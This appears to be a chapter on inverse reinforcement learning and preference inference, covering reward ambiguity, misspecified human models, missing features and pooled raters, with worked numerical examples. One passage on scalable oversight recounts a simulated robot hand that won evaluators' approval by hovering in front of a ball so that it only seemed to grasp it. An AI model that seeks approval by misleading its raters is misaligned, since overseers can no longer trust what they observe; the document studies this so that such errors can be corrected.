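| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Undervalues anything delayed | Hot lunches are better than sandwiches |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the worker in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the worker in fact does, 0 for anything else |
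| Ignores the reward and follows the observed policy | Zero everywhere |

Only the top row seems to describe a person. The obvious way to exclude the others is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward.

Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits can have a program much shorter than the policy's own. Given a program for the policy, we can write any of the bottom three rows with only a few more lines, so they are among the simplest explanations. The top row needs much more detail to match a real person. In one experiment on anchoring, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than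 for wine. A full account of a person's biases would have to include the size of each such effect. It would also have to specify what counts as a bias, and people's judgements about this vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions.

If a planner and a reward fit the behaviour, the opposite reward also fits it when paired with a planner that reverses whatever reward it receives. Reversing both takes almost no extra code, so we can't use simplicity to decide whether the worker loves or hates hot lunches.

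The argument about the bottom three rows depends on every sensible explanation being long, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples but do not prove. The argument about signs doesn't depend on this, because even if the sensible explanation were the shortest of all, its opposite would be nearly as short. Both arguments require a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short to write, as they are in ordinary languages. The problem remained when Armstrong and Mindermann also counted a program's running time as part of its complexity.

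Observing the agent in a second environment solved the earlier problem with the red bus, but it can't solve this one in general, because the policy here already specifies what the person does in every situation. If a helper has to act without knowing the reward, then whatever it does, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

### Learning how people go wrong

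Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that no observation can supply. Assuming a Boltzmann model with a positive $\beta$ is one example, since it excludes people who seek out the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations, because they often agree about who is behaving irrationally.

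They illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens, and she calls. Her call could mean that she wants the money and thinks, from the cards, that she will probably win. It could also mean that she wants to flatter Bob by losing, and thinks from his confident manner that he has the tens. If we could see how she decides, we could check whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. In practice, we would watch what she does when she knows his hand, but that settles the question only if we assume that she generally acts in line with what she wants.

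An observer who assumes the general form of the planner can learn its details from data. We did this with the two waits for lunch, where we let the discount factor vary but kept the rest of the Boltzmann model fixed. Armstrong and Mindermann report that Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman used Bayes' rule to infer preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) and related work. In hyperbolic discounting, value drops steeply over short delays and more slowly over long ones, so people can change their minds as a tempting option gets closer.

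Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn biases of any kind from demonstrations on similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. It helps to already know the reward for some task. If we know that somebody is trying to win at chess, we can learn something about how they plan from their bad moves. To apply what we learn to other tasks, we have to assume that they plan the same way when they aren't playing chess.

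Even a planner learned in this way may change over time. A beginner's feature average mixes early mistakes with later, better choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on modelling human error treats the person's policy as fixed, and instead infers the reward of somebody who is still learning.

Some apparent errors come from false beliefs. If someone steering an unfamiliar robot arm keeps overshooting a cup, an observer who assumes the person understands the controls will think they want something behind the cup. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, inferred people's beliefs about what their actions would do, which made the learned rewards more accurate.

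Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, apply the same idea to people who rate a machine's behaviour. In an earlier experiment, evaluators watched a simulated robot hand on video and sometimes approved because it seemed to have grasped a ball, when it was only in front of it. Lang and Forré treat the rating of an observation $o$ as

$$w\cdot b(o)$$

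where $b(o)$ lists how strongly the person believes each feature is present. If we know these beliefs, we can credit the approval to grasping, which the person thought they saw, and not to hovering in front of the ball.

This works only if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough. Suppose the two features are "near the ball" and "grasped", and the evaluator believes that the ball is grasped whenever the hand is near it. The believed features are then always (1, 1) or (0, 0), so the ratings determine only the sum of the two weights. A side view that shows the hand near the ball but not holding it adds (1, 0), and the ratings then determine each weight. More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every feature list possible in the environment can be produced by scaling and adding the believed lists.

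To use this result, the observer has to know the person's features and beliefs, and Lang and Forré don't think anybody can specify them exactly. They propose a model flexible enough to include the true one. It might be built from a large AI model. So far this is theory, with no experiments.

### How much harm a wrong model does

No model of a person will be perfect, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that small errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two rewards from 0 to 1, after removing differences in scale and shaping. A distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies the same way. If the observer is wrong by any amount about the discount factor or about what actions lead to, the distance between the true and inferred rewards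 can reach 0.5 or more, which means that the two have almost nothing in common.

The traveller who takes the red bus to the beach shows why. Suppose the traveller's discount factor is 0.90 and the observer assumes 0.91. A reward of −901 for the red ride, 1,000 for the swim and 4 for the blue ride fits the observed choices perfectly, because −901 + 0.91 × 1,000 = 9, the correct total for the red route. But the large numbers come from a shaping term that doesn't cancel under the traveller's real discount factor, so the total becomes −1 and the blue bus is better.

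Such rewards are strange, since the traveller would have to hate the ride almost exactly as much as they love the swim. If every reward had to lie between −10 and 10, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor could change the red route's total by at most 0.1, too little to reverse a preference of 5. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the true reward would have to satisfy the restriction too.

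They also prove that small errors in the observed policy can lead to large errors in the reward. A person who takes one of two options 51 percent of the time and a person who takes it 49 percent of the time have opposite preferences, and the distance between their rewards is 1, the maximum. But someone who is almost indifferent loses little when we get their preference wrong, at least in the same environment.

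Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They also give a worst-case result for continuous actions. For any set of recorded actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The construction has to distort the person's behaviour at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

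Under two further assumptions, they prove that the average squared error in the reward's parameters is at most a constant times the error in the model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choices and the predicted ones. The first assumption is that only one reward fits the data best. The second, strong log-concavity, roughly means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes a person who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Most of the biases they simulated seemed to satisfy it, but they also give a simple navigation problem that doesn't.

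The bounds for particular biases are very loose. With five actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and a person who acts with a discount factor of 0.8 when the observer assumes 0.9, the bound on the divergence is 50. Even a model that gave a probability of one in a million to everything the person did would have a divergence of no more than 14. So the theory supports improving the model of the person but doesn't establish how good that model has to be.

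Hong and colleagues ran experiments in three small grids, where an agent could stop at a nearby point worth 1 or cross dangerous ground to a goal of unknown value, and 30 percent of moves went astray. An agent that underestimates this risk heads for the goal too readily, so the observer overestimates the goal's value. They varied the size of this mistake and, separately, the agent's impatience. The error in the inferred reward grew at most in proportion to the error in the observer's model of the agent.

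Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then tried to infer the position of the pad. As they mixed more of this policy into the observer's model, the inferred position became more accurate, and small errors in the model never caused large errors in the inferred position.

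These tests each inferred a single number, the value of a goal or the position of a pad, so the large cancelling rewards in the bus example had little chance to arise. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters. Weights of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but describe opposite preferences. The human test had a further advantage because Hong and colleagues used the players' own behaviour to improve the model. An observer would usually need to find a better model some other way.

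The experiments are probably the better guide when the reward is a short list of features with moderate weights, and reasonable models should then give reasonable weights. The worst-case results are a serious warning for anyone learning an unrestricted reward. Some errors do serious damage even in simpler settings. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier work in which assuming the wrong set of options was sometimes catastrophic. Collecting more data doesn't correct a wrong model. Villin and colleagues show that if an expert's behaviour fits a reward slightly different from the true one, more demonstrations reduce the random error but never remove the bias.

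### A feature nobody measured

An observer with a perfect model of how people choose can still misjudge their aims if the list of features is incomplete. Suppose a cyclist picks one of two routes every morning. One is lined with trees and one isn't, and one has light traffic and the other heavy. The cyclist gives light traffic a weight of 2 and doesn't care about trees. On 90 percent of mornings, the route with trees is also the one with light traffic.

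The cyclist takes the quiet route 88 percent of the time, and therefore takes the route with trees on 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 80 percent of mornings. An observer who recorded only the trees infers a weight of

$$\ln\frac{0.805}{0.195} = 1.42$$

on trees, when the true weight is zero. Most of the weight on traffic has passed to the feature that goes with it.

In this town, the error does little harm. A navigation app that always suggested the route with trees would suggest the quiet one on 90 percent of mornings, slightly more often than the cyclist takes it. In a town where trees and traffic are unrelated, the app would suggest the quiet route only half the time, while the cyclist would still take it on 88 percent of mornings. Some of Brown and Young's maze agents made a similar error when they pursued red things, but there the agent, rather than the observer, picked up a feature that had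 merely accompanied the goal in training.

A missing feature distorts the weights inferred for the other features, even when it is unrelated to those features. Suppose the cyclist also has a weight of 1 on flat roads, and the flat route is equally likely to be quiet or busy. The cyclist takes the flat route 95 percent of the time when it is quiet and 27 percent when it is busy, or 61 percent overall. An observer who doesn't record traffic infers a weight of 0.45 on flat roads, less than half the true value, because the effect of traffic looks like noise.

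More rides won't correct either error. The cyclist also can't use demonstrations to teach an app to look for quiet roads if the app has no traffic data. The best it can learn is a substitute, such as "take the route with trees". A teacher who knows this should give the app traffic data rather than more demonstrations.

Once the observer records traffic, the 10 percent of mornings when the busy route has the trees are enough to separate the weight on trees from the weight on traffic. If trees and quiet always went together, the observer would need to set up a choice where they don't. Twenty choices between routes with equal traffic would typically be enough. The cyclist would take the route with trees about ten times, which gives a weight on trees of 0 with a 95 percent interval from about −0.9 to 0.9 and rules out 1.42.

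The observer could also ask the cyclist what matters. The cyclist might say "I go where there's less traffic", which would give the observer a feature missing from the list. No analysis of the recorded features could do that. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) aims to recover misaligned rewards through targeted explanations. But people can be wrong about their own reasons, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that question order changes how people judge their own values. So it makes sense to use the answer to decide which feature to measure, and then estimate the feature's weight from choices.

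### Records with errors and gaps

Sometimes the observer has the right features but the records contain mistakes. In the earlier example of a person who takes the option with some feature 80 times in 100, suppose the observer's equipment confuses the two options 10 percent of the time. The recorded share is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the inferred weight falls from 1.39 to 1.05. If the observer knows the error rate $e$, the correction is easy:

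$$p = \frac{p_{\text{recorded}} - e}{1 - 2e} = \frac{0.74 - 0.1}{0.8} = 0.8$$

The closer the error rate is to one half, the less the record reveals about the person's choices. At one half, it reveals nothing.

The problem is harder when the agent could see something that the data leave out. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the data don't include blood pressure, an ordinary analysis implies that B is the better treatment and that doctors get a quarter of their decisions wrong, even though they got every decision right.

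Benac and colleagues estimate how much missing information there would have to be for the expert's actions to look optimal, without trying to reconstruct that information. Their method first fits an ordinary reward to the recorded data, using the maximum causal entropy model. It then holds that reward fixed and gives each trajectory its own small set of adjustments, which raise or lower the reward for particular actions in particular regions of the recorded states. A penalty keeps the adjustments as small as possible, and their average size is the measure of missing information. The method counts each adjustment once per trajectory, so a hidden fact that affects several decisions doesn't count several times.

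They tested this on navigation tasks, a simulator of chemotherapy decisions and real intensive-care records. In the navigation tasks, the expert knew whether to turn left or right, but the observer saw only positions. The table shows how often each stage matched the expert's action. For navigation, it covers only the places where the hidden information mattered.

| Data | Ordinary reward | With adjustments | Size of adjustments |
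|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden turn | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two turns with one hidden cause | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two turns with separate causes | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer, one weak feature missing | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer, two tissue measures and time only | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer, time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
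| Intensive care, time and weak features | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The adjustments vary in size as expected. Two turns with one hidden cause need no more adjustment than a single turn, while two turns with separate causes need about twice as much. In the cancer simulator, the adjustments grow as the researchers hide more features. They are also largest around the months when the ordinary reward predicts treatment badly, which helps show where the data are incomplete.

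The intensive-care records cover patients with low blood pressure. For each hour, they list 14 clinical variables and whether the clinician chose a vasopressor, intravenous fluid, both or neither. Adding features that barely predict treatment left the size almost unchanged, so the measure depends on more than the number of features. Adding all the recorded features cut the size by more than half.

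Benac and colleagues report an accuracy of about 90 percent, compared with 50 to 60 percent for earlier methods on the same task. This is less impressive than it looks, because their method fits the adjustments to the same actions it then reproduces. With 30 regions and four actions, each patient's stay has up to 120 adjustments, although the penalty pushes many of them towards zero. The sizes of the adjustments can only be compared between versions of the same task, because they depend on how much noise is assumed.

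Even with every recorded feature included, the intensive-care data still need adjustments of 5.63. Benac and colleagues suggest that clinicians used information missing from the database, such as bedside assessments. Mistakes or differences in clinicians' habits would also require adjustments. The method can't separate these causes because it assumes that the clinicians acted almost optimally. If a hospital recorded the bedside assessments and the analysis were repeated with them, any drop below 5.63 would show how much their absence had contributed.

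## Averaging over people and applying the result to others

The intensive-care records came from many clinicians and the Pittsburgh taxi records from 25 drivers, but each analysis fitted one reward to its whole group. Pooling gives the observer more data about the average, but the more people differ, the less well that average describes the people in the group or anyone outside it.

### Teachers who nearly agree

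Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, start from the easiest case, in which $n$ teachers want roughly the same thing. The teachers share a set of weights $w$, but teacher $i$ follows the best policy for $w+\eta_i$, where $\eta_i$ is random noise. The observer records one trajectory from each teacher and looks for a policy that does well under $w$. Noothigattu and colleagues defend the assumption of shared weights and individual noise with an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls, who compared morality to grammar, where people may share the rules and still apply them imperfectly.

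They compare the learner with a policy that picks one teacher at random and copies that teacher throughout. This policy's feature expectation is the average of the teachers' feature expectations, so a program that matches the pooled profile earns almost the same reward by the shared weights. The theorem guarantees a difference of at most $\epsilon$, with probability $1-\delta$, if the program comes within $\epsilon/3$ of the pooled profile, the trajectories are long enough, and the number of teachers is

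$$n \geq \frac{72\,k\ln(2/\delta)}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With 15 features, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that means about 398,000 teachers, each recorded for 46 steps. A sample this large may be feasible, since an earlier project collected judgments on ethical dilemmas from 1.3 million people.

Copying a random teacher is a good goal only if the teachers do well themselves. Let $\mu^*$ be the feature expectation of the best policy for the shared weights, and $\mu_i$ that of teacher $i$. By their own weights, teacher $i$ does at least as well with $\mu_i$ as with $\mu^*$, so $(w+\eta_i)\cdot\mu_i \geq (w+\eta_i)\cdot\mu^*$. Rearranging gives

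$$w\cdot(\mu^*-\mu_i) \leq \eta_i\cdot(\mu_i-\mu^*)$$

The left-hand side is the teacher's loss, measured by the shared weights. If the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average loss is at most $2k\sigma/(1-\gamma)$. With 15 features and $\sigma = 0.1$, this bound is 30, and no policy can earn more than 39. Noothigattu and colleagues construct an example where the loss grows in proportion to $k\sigma$, but their example needs 16,385 actions when there are 15 features, so the loss should be much smaller in most problems.

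More teachers don't remove this loss. Suppose people choose between three holidays, which we score for sunshine and culture:

| Holiday | Sunshine | Culture | Reward with shared weights of 1 and 1 | Share of teachers who choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 1 | 2 | 22% |
| Beach | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 39% |
| Museums | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 39% |

The shares assume that each weight has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The balanced holiday is best by the shared weights, but the noise leads most teachers to choose one of the others. The pooled profile is about (0.81, 0.81), and a learner can match it only by choosing each holiday as often as the teachers do. That learner scores 1.6 on average, instead of the 2 it would get by always choosing the balanced holiday.

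An observer who knows the size of the noise can do better here. Noothigattu and colleagues search for the shared weights that would produce how often people chose each option, then take the best option for those weights. In simulations with 500 teachers and options like these, their method nearly always found the best option, except when that option was barely better than the others or the noise was very large. Taking the most popular option failed once the best one received less than a third of the choices. But the method works only for single choices, and they guarantee that its search finds the right answer only when there are enough features relative to the number of options.

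In the worst case, no algorithm does better than choosing each holiday as often as the teachers do. The proof adds more features to the holidays, so that under each of three different sets of shared weights, a third of the teachers choose each holiday. Each set makes a different holiday the best, and even an infinite record of choices can't show which set is right. Any algorithm must choose at least one holiday no more than a third of the time. If that holiday is the best, the algorithm does no better than a learner that copies the teachers' shares.

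They also tested feature matching on two 10-by-10 grids, with 50 teachers and 30 recorded steps from each. In both, the learner's reward was almost identical to that from copying random teachers. On a sailing task with ten features, doubling the noise from 0.5 to 1 reduced the average teacher's reward from 14.27 to 9.84. On the other grid, where an agent fetched milk while soothing crying babies and trying not to disturb quiet ones, the same doubling reduced it from 3.93 to 0.39. The teachers in this second task are hard to call like-minded at the higher noise level, because the shared weights for the babies were only 0.5 and −0.5. With noise of 1, about 31 percent of the teachers would rather avoid a crying baby, and the same share would enjoy disturbing a quiet one.

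### A group average that describes nobody

Suppose half the customers of a canteen want a spiciness of 2, the other half want 8, and everyone gets what they want. The pooled profile is 5, which matches nobody's preference. If customers accept dishes according to the bell curve we used for the diner whose target was 8, with a tolerance of 1, about 1 percent would accept a 5, while half would accept a 2.

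Fitting weights to the pooled choices doesn't help either. Offered a 2 and a 5, half the customers take each, and they split evenly again when offered a 5 and an 8. A logit model therefore rates the three dishes as equally good and predicts that each will get a third of the orders when all three are on the menu, but in fact nobody orders the 5.

If the record shows who ordered what, the observer can find this problem by calculating each customer's average separately. The problem occurred in a real study by Jern and colleagues, in which students judged electric shocks and their average ranking hid several distinct groups.

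### How people's tastes spread

Differences between real people may be more complicated than a split between two targets. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, compared several accounts of these differences on ten public datasets with about 20,000 people. In the simplest account, everyone judges alike. In the next, people judge by the same features and agree on which direction is better for each one, but weight the features differently. A more flexible account lets someone prefer the opposite direction to the majority, and the most flexible one adds personal reactions to particular items. Higashi tested each account on people whose judgments were not used in training. A neural network estimated each new person's preferences from some of their judgments, often only 20, and predicted the rest.

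For faces, differences in emphasis between people were enough to make predictions fitted to each person more accurate than the average rating. Using 20 ratings from each of 2,501 people raised the correlation between predicted and actual attractiveness ratings from 0.590, for the average rating, to 0.622. Only 1.6 percent of these people had weights that, taken together, pointed against the group's.

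The results were different for artworks. The LAPIS dataset has 553 people's ratings of 11,723 artworks. These people differed most in how much they preferred figurative to abstract art. On average they preferred figurative art, but 28 percent preferred abstract art, so for them the group average has the wrong sign on the feature that matters most.

The preferences form a single hump whose average is 0.62 standard deviations from zero. A bell curve in that position would put 27 percent of people on the other side of zero, almost exactly the 28 percent Higashi found, so this 28 percent isn't a separate type of person.

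Higashi then looked at 129 university students in Japan and China who had rated 2,345 of the same artworks. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, with each person's preferences estimated from 100 ratings.

| People predicted | Source of the model | Everyone alike | Personal emphasis | Opposite preferences allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPIS raters | LAPIS raters | 0.432 | 0.554 | 0.575 |
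| Students | Students | 0.473 | 0.501 | 0.508 |
| Students | LAPIS raters | 0.466 | 0.508 | 0.516 |

The LAPIS group's average judgment predicted the students almost as well as the students' own average did. With personal ratings added, the LAPIS model did slightly better than the students' own model, perhaps because it had more training data. But the students differed from each other much less: only 3.1 percent of them had weights that pointed against their group's overall, compared with 9.6 percent of the LAPIS raters. So an average and a set of features can transfer to a new group even when the two groups differ in how much their members disagree.

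Higashi can't tell whether culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale caused the difference in spread. The analysis was also exploratory, since he settled on the accounts after analysing the first dataset. Going against the majority didn't seem to be a personality trait, because students who did so on art were no more likely to do so on fashion or landscapes.

### Separating the people in a pool

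One remedy for mixed groups is to cluster the records. Noothigattu and colleagues cite methods by Babeş-Vroman and others (2011) and by Choi and Kim (2012) for an agent with several intentions, each with its own reward. These methods sort the observations into clusters and assume that each cluster comes from one intention. In the canteen, we could guess two targets, assign each customer to the nearer one, replace each target with the average of its customers' choices, and repeat. If our first guesses were 4 and 6, we would reach 2 and 8 after one round.

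Clustering also returns groups when there aren't any. Splitting the LAPIS raters' bell curve into two clusters gives averages of 1.42 and −0.18 standard deviations. We would then report one group that strongly prefers figurative art and another that slightly prefers abstract art, although most people are in between.

Sometimes the record shows only how often each option sold, with no way to link the choices of one customer. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, ask when these totals determine how many people of each type there are. They write the observed shares as $p = M\pi$, where $\pi$ lists the share of each type and each column of $M$ gives one type's probabilities of choosing each option. Here is an example with three curries:

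| Dish | Vegans | Vegetarians | Meat-eaters | Observed share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 32% |
| Cheese | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 33% |
| Lamb | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 35% |

Only meat-eaters buy lamb, and they buy it half the time, so they make up 0.35/0.5 = 70 percent of customers. They account for 21 points of the cheese sales. Vegetarians must account for the other 12, so they make up 12/0.6 = 20 percent of customers. The remaining 10 percent are vegans.

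Kops and colleagues prove that the equation has a unique solution, apart from rare coincidences in the probabilities, exactly when we can pair every type with a different option that it might choose. Here we can pair vegans with vegetable curry, vegetarians with cheese and meat-eaters with lamb. Because this is the only possible pairing, the coincidences can't occur. If some customers avoided cheese and meat because of allergies, they and the vegans would both have only the vegetable curry, and we couldn't use sales figures to tell the two groups apart.

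The pairing depends only on which dishes each type might choose, but the calculation also depends on how likely each type is to choose them. If meat-eaters buy lamb 70 percent of the time instead of 50, the same sales imply that only half of the customers are meat-eaters. Observing the same people several times can help, and Kops and colleagues give conditions under which such records determine both these probabilities and the share of people in each type.

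A model with shared features and personal weights doesn't need to sort people into types. Everyone's choices help determine the features, and each person's choices determine how much those features matter to them. Higashi's models work this way, and so does the personalisation method in Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), *What's In My Human Feedback?*, which studies people's choices between AI-written answers. With a few choices from each person, personal weights improved predictions of that person's other choices. Movva and colleagues point out that a designer can make only some of the weights personal. For example, a system could learn that someone prefers paragraphs to bullet points without also learning to flatter their political views.

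### Learning to share from two groups

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, went further and tried to apply a group's average preferences to a new task. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. Everyone played a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, in which three onions make a soup and each soup earns ten points. In the rounds that supplied the main data, the participant's onions were close to the stove, while the other player had to walk much further for theirs. The participant could help by putting an onion on a shared counter, but this used up time in a one-minute round. The other player was really a computer program that kept asking for help.

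| | White participants | Latino participants |
|---|---|---|
| Onions shared per soup in the first round | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Learned value of the other player having an onion | 0.08 | 0.27 |

Oliveira and colleagues learned the values by training a neural network with the maximum-entropy method, separately for each group. They used 2,958 short recordings from the first round, each starting when a participant picked up an onion and ending when the onion went into the pot or onto the shared counter. The participant shared the onion in 476 of these recordings. The values are scaled so that having onions in one's own pot is worth 1.

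The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but group membership explains only about 4 percent of the variation in sharing. The standard deviations, 0.21 for White participants and 0.28 for Latino participants, were much larger than the gap of 0.10 between the averages. Someone's group is therefore a poor predictor of how much that person will share, and an agent trained on either group represents an average that many members don't resemble.

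The groups also differed in gender balance, with women making up 78 percent of the White participants and 52 percent of the Latino participants. Oliveira and colleagues report that gender and political leaning influenced behaviour too. Recent experience also affected sharing. In the second round, participants swapped sides, and half of them met a program that gave them onions. When participants returned to the easier side, those who had been given onions shared about twice as much as before, while the others barely changed. The difference between White and Latino participants was significant only in the first round. The agents learned how each group behaved in its first minute of play, which may not reflect a lasting cultural value.

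Oliveira and colleagues then tested the learned rewards in six new kitchens with different distances. In every kitchen, the reward learned from Latino participants favoured sharing more than the one learned from White participants. They measured this by dividing the average reward along a sharing path by the average along a cooking path, which compares the reward functions without counting onions.

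The most ambitious test applied the learned values to a new task about money. At each of 100 steps, the agent could keep its money or donate one unit to a poorer agent. Both agents had random expenses that averaged 1.2 units per step. The donor earned an average of about 1.25 units per step and the other agent only 0.25, so the donor had little to spare and the other agent kept running out. The researchers adapted the learned values to this task by hand, replacing "the other player has an onion" with "the other agent has money" and "onions in my pot" with "I have money". They added a penalty for running out of money and trained one agent on each group's values. Over 100 runs, the agent trained on the Latino group's values donated more often than the one trained on the White group's. Both tended to give when they had plenty and the other agent had nothing.

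This result mostly follows from the set-up. The Latino-trained agent received a reward of 0.27 whenever the other agent had money, and the White-trained agent received 0.08, so we would expect the former to give more. The test shows that a learned reward can guide behaviour in a new task once someone has translated its features. No people played the money game, so we can't conclude that White and Latino people would differ in the same way there. The test also relies on the size of the learned values, and the Latino value is more than three times the White one, although Latino participants shared only 1.7 times as many onions.

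Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that people still need to play the money game and give a good reason to doubt that one game is enough. In an earlier study, Maasai men in East Africa played an economic game about trust differently when the researcher described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

### Reusing features with new people

Taking only the features from one group and letting each new person supply their own weights is less risky. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, did this with signals for Kuri, a small home robot. They asked 25 people to design four signals to show users that the robot was waiting for a command, searching for an item, carrying it, or in need of help to fetch it. Each signal combined a video, a sound and a head movement, chosen from 5,192 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 movements.

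The participants could browse up to a hundred options at a time and try any of them on the robot. Dennler and colleagues used these trials as training data. They trained a neural network to turn each option into a list of features, so that two options the same person had tried would be closer together than one they had tried and one they had ignored. For a pair $A$ and $P$ from the same set and an option $N$ from the other, the network's loss is

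$$\max\left[d(A,P) - d(A,N) + \alpha,\ 0\right]$$

where $d$ is the squared distance between two feature lists and $\alpha$ is a safety margin. The loss is zero once $N$ is further from $A$ than $P$ is, by at least that margin.

A different group of 42 people then ranked robot signals, and a logit model learned each person's preferences from the rankings. Compared with features learned from the videos, sounds and movements alone, the new features captured more of what people cared about, needed fewer rankings and fewer dimensions, and seemed easier to explain. This is evidence that the features transfer to new people, though both groups judged the same kind of signals on the same robot. In the training data, every option that a person didn't try counts as ignored, including options they may never have scrolled to, so availability can affect the learned features as well as the weights.

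### New people and new rules

Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, studied profiles, which are descriptions that help a language model play a participant in an economic experiment. Another language model scores a real participant's record from 0 to 10 on features such as "withdrawal after adverse peer behaviour", which means contributing less after others behave selfishly. Na and colleagues chose the most useful features using one set of experiments, then tested them on new participants playing the same kind of game under different rules.

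They used three kinds of game. In public-goods games, people decide how much to contribute to a shared fund. In bargaining games, three people trade chips without knowing how much the others value them. In money-request games, two players each ask for an amount of money, and in the classic version a player gets a bonus for asking for exactly one unit less than the other. The table shows how closely the simulated results matched the human ones. A score of 0 is as close as an uninformed guess would come, and 100 is as close as we would expect a second sample of people to come.

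| Game | No profile | Best general-purpose description | Best single feature | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | −1.0 | 18.6 | 65.5 | 62.5 |
| Bargaining | 40.5 | 50.8 | 77.5 | 53.1 |
| Money requests | 12.2 | 37.1 | 73.5 | 70.8 |

The general-purpose descriptions came from existing collections of backgrounds and survey answers. A single well-chosen feature beat them in every game, and adding more features did not clearly help. But the profiles did not transfer reliably to a different kind of game. Profiles from money-request games scored −68.0 when Na and colleagues used them to simulate public-goods games, much worse than using no profile.

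These scores measure how well the simulation reproduces the results of a whole population. Na and colleagues didn't test whether a profile predicts what the same person will do next. The good score in the money-request games also pools choices made under many payoff rules. When they compared simulated and human choices rule by rule, the simulation with no profile did better. The profiles helped the simulation produce roughly the right mix of requests overall, but it made those requests under the wrong rules.

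### When the system chooses for people

A system that predicts people may also make them look more alike than they are. Na and colleagues cite work showing that language models can understate the variation within a demographic group, and that adding detail to descriptions can make simulated people less distinct. That evidence comes from simulations, but a system that uses a group average to choose for people can have the same effect.

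Suppose a gallery app has only a few ratings from each visitor and combines them with the group average. Tastes for figurative art have the LAPIS distribution, with a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error in each visitor's own estimate also has a standard deviation of 1. The best guess is halfway between the visitor's estimate and 0.62. A visitor whose ratings suggest −1, a clear preference for abstract art, gets an estimate of −0.19. The combined estimates vary less than visitors' actual tastes, with a standard deviation of 0.71 rather than 1, so the app puts only 19 percent of visitors on the abstract side when 27 percent belong there.

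Each of these estimates is the most accurate one available, but together they vary less than the visitors' actual tastes. If the app then shows mostly figurative art to everyone with a positive estimate, its records will contain fewer choices of abstract art than people would have made on their own. A profile built from those records would move further towards the group average. Asking each visitor for more ratings and occasionally showing them art outside their estimated tastes both reduce the problem.

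### Raters who reward opposite things

Companies that train AI systems pool choices on a very large scale by asking people which of two answers is better and training the system to produce the kind they prefer. Movva and colleagues examined seven datasets of such choices. Their program first learned 32 features that describe how the two answers in a pair tend to differ, without using people's choices. A language model then described each feature in words, and a logit model estimated its effect on people's choices for answers of equal length.

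| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7% |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8% |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14% |

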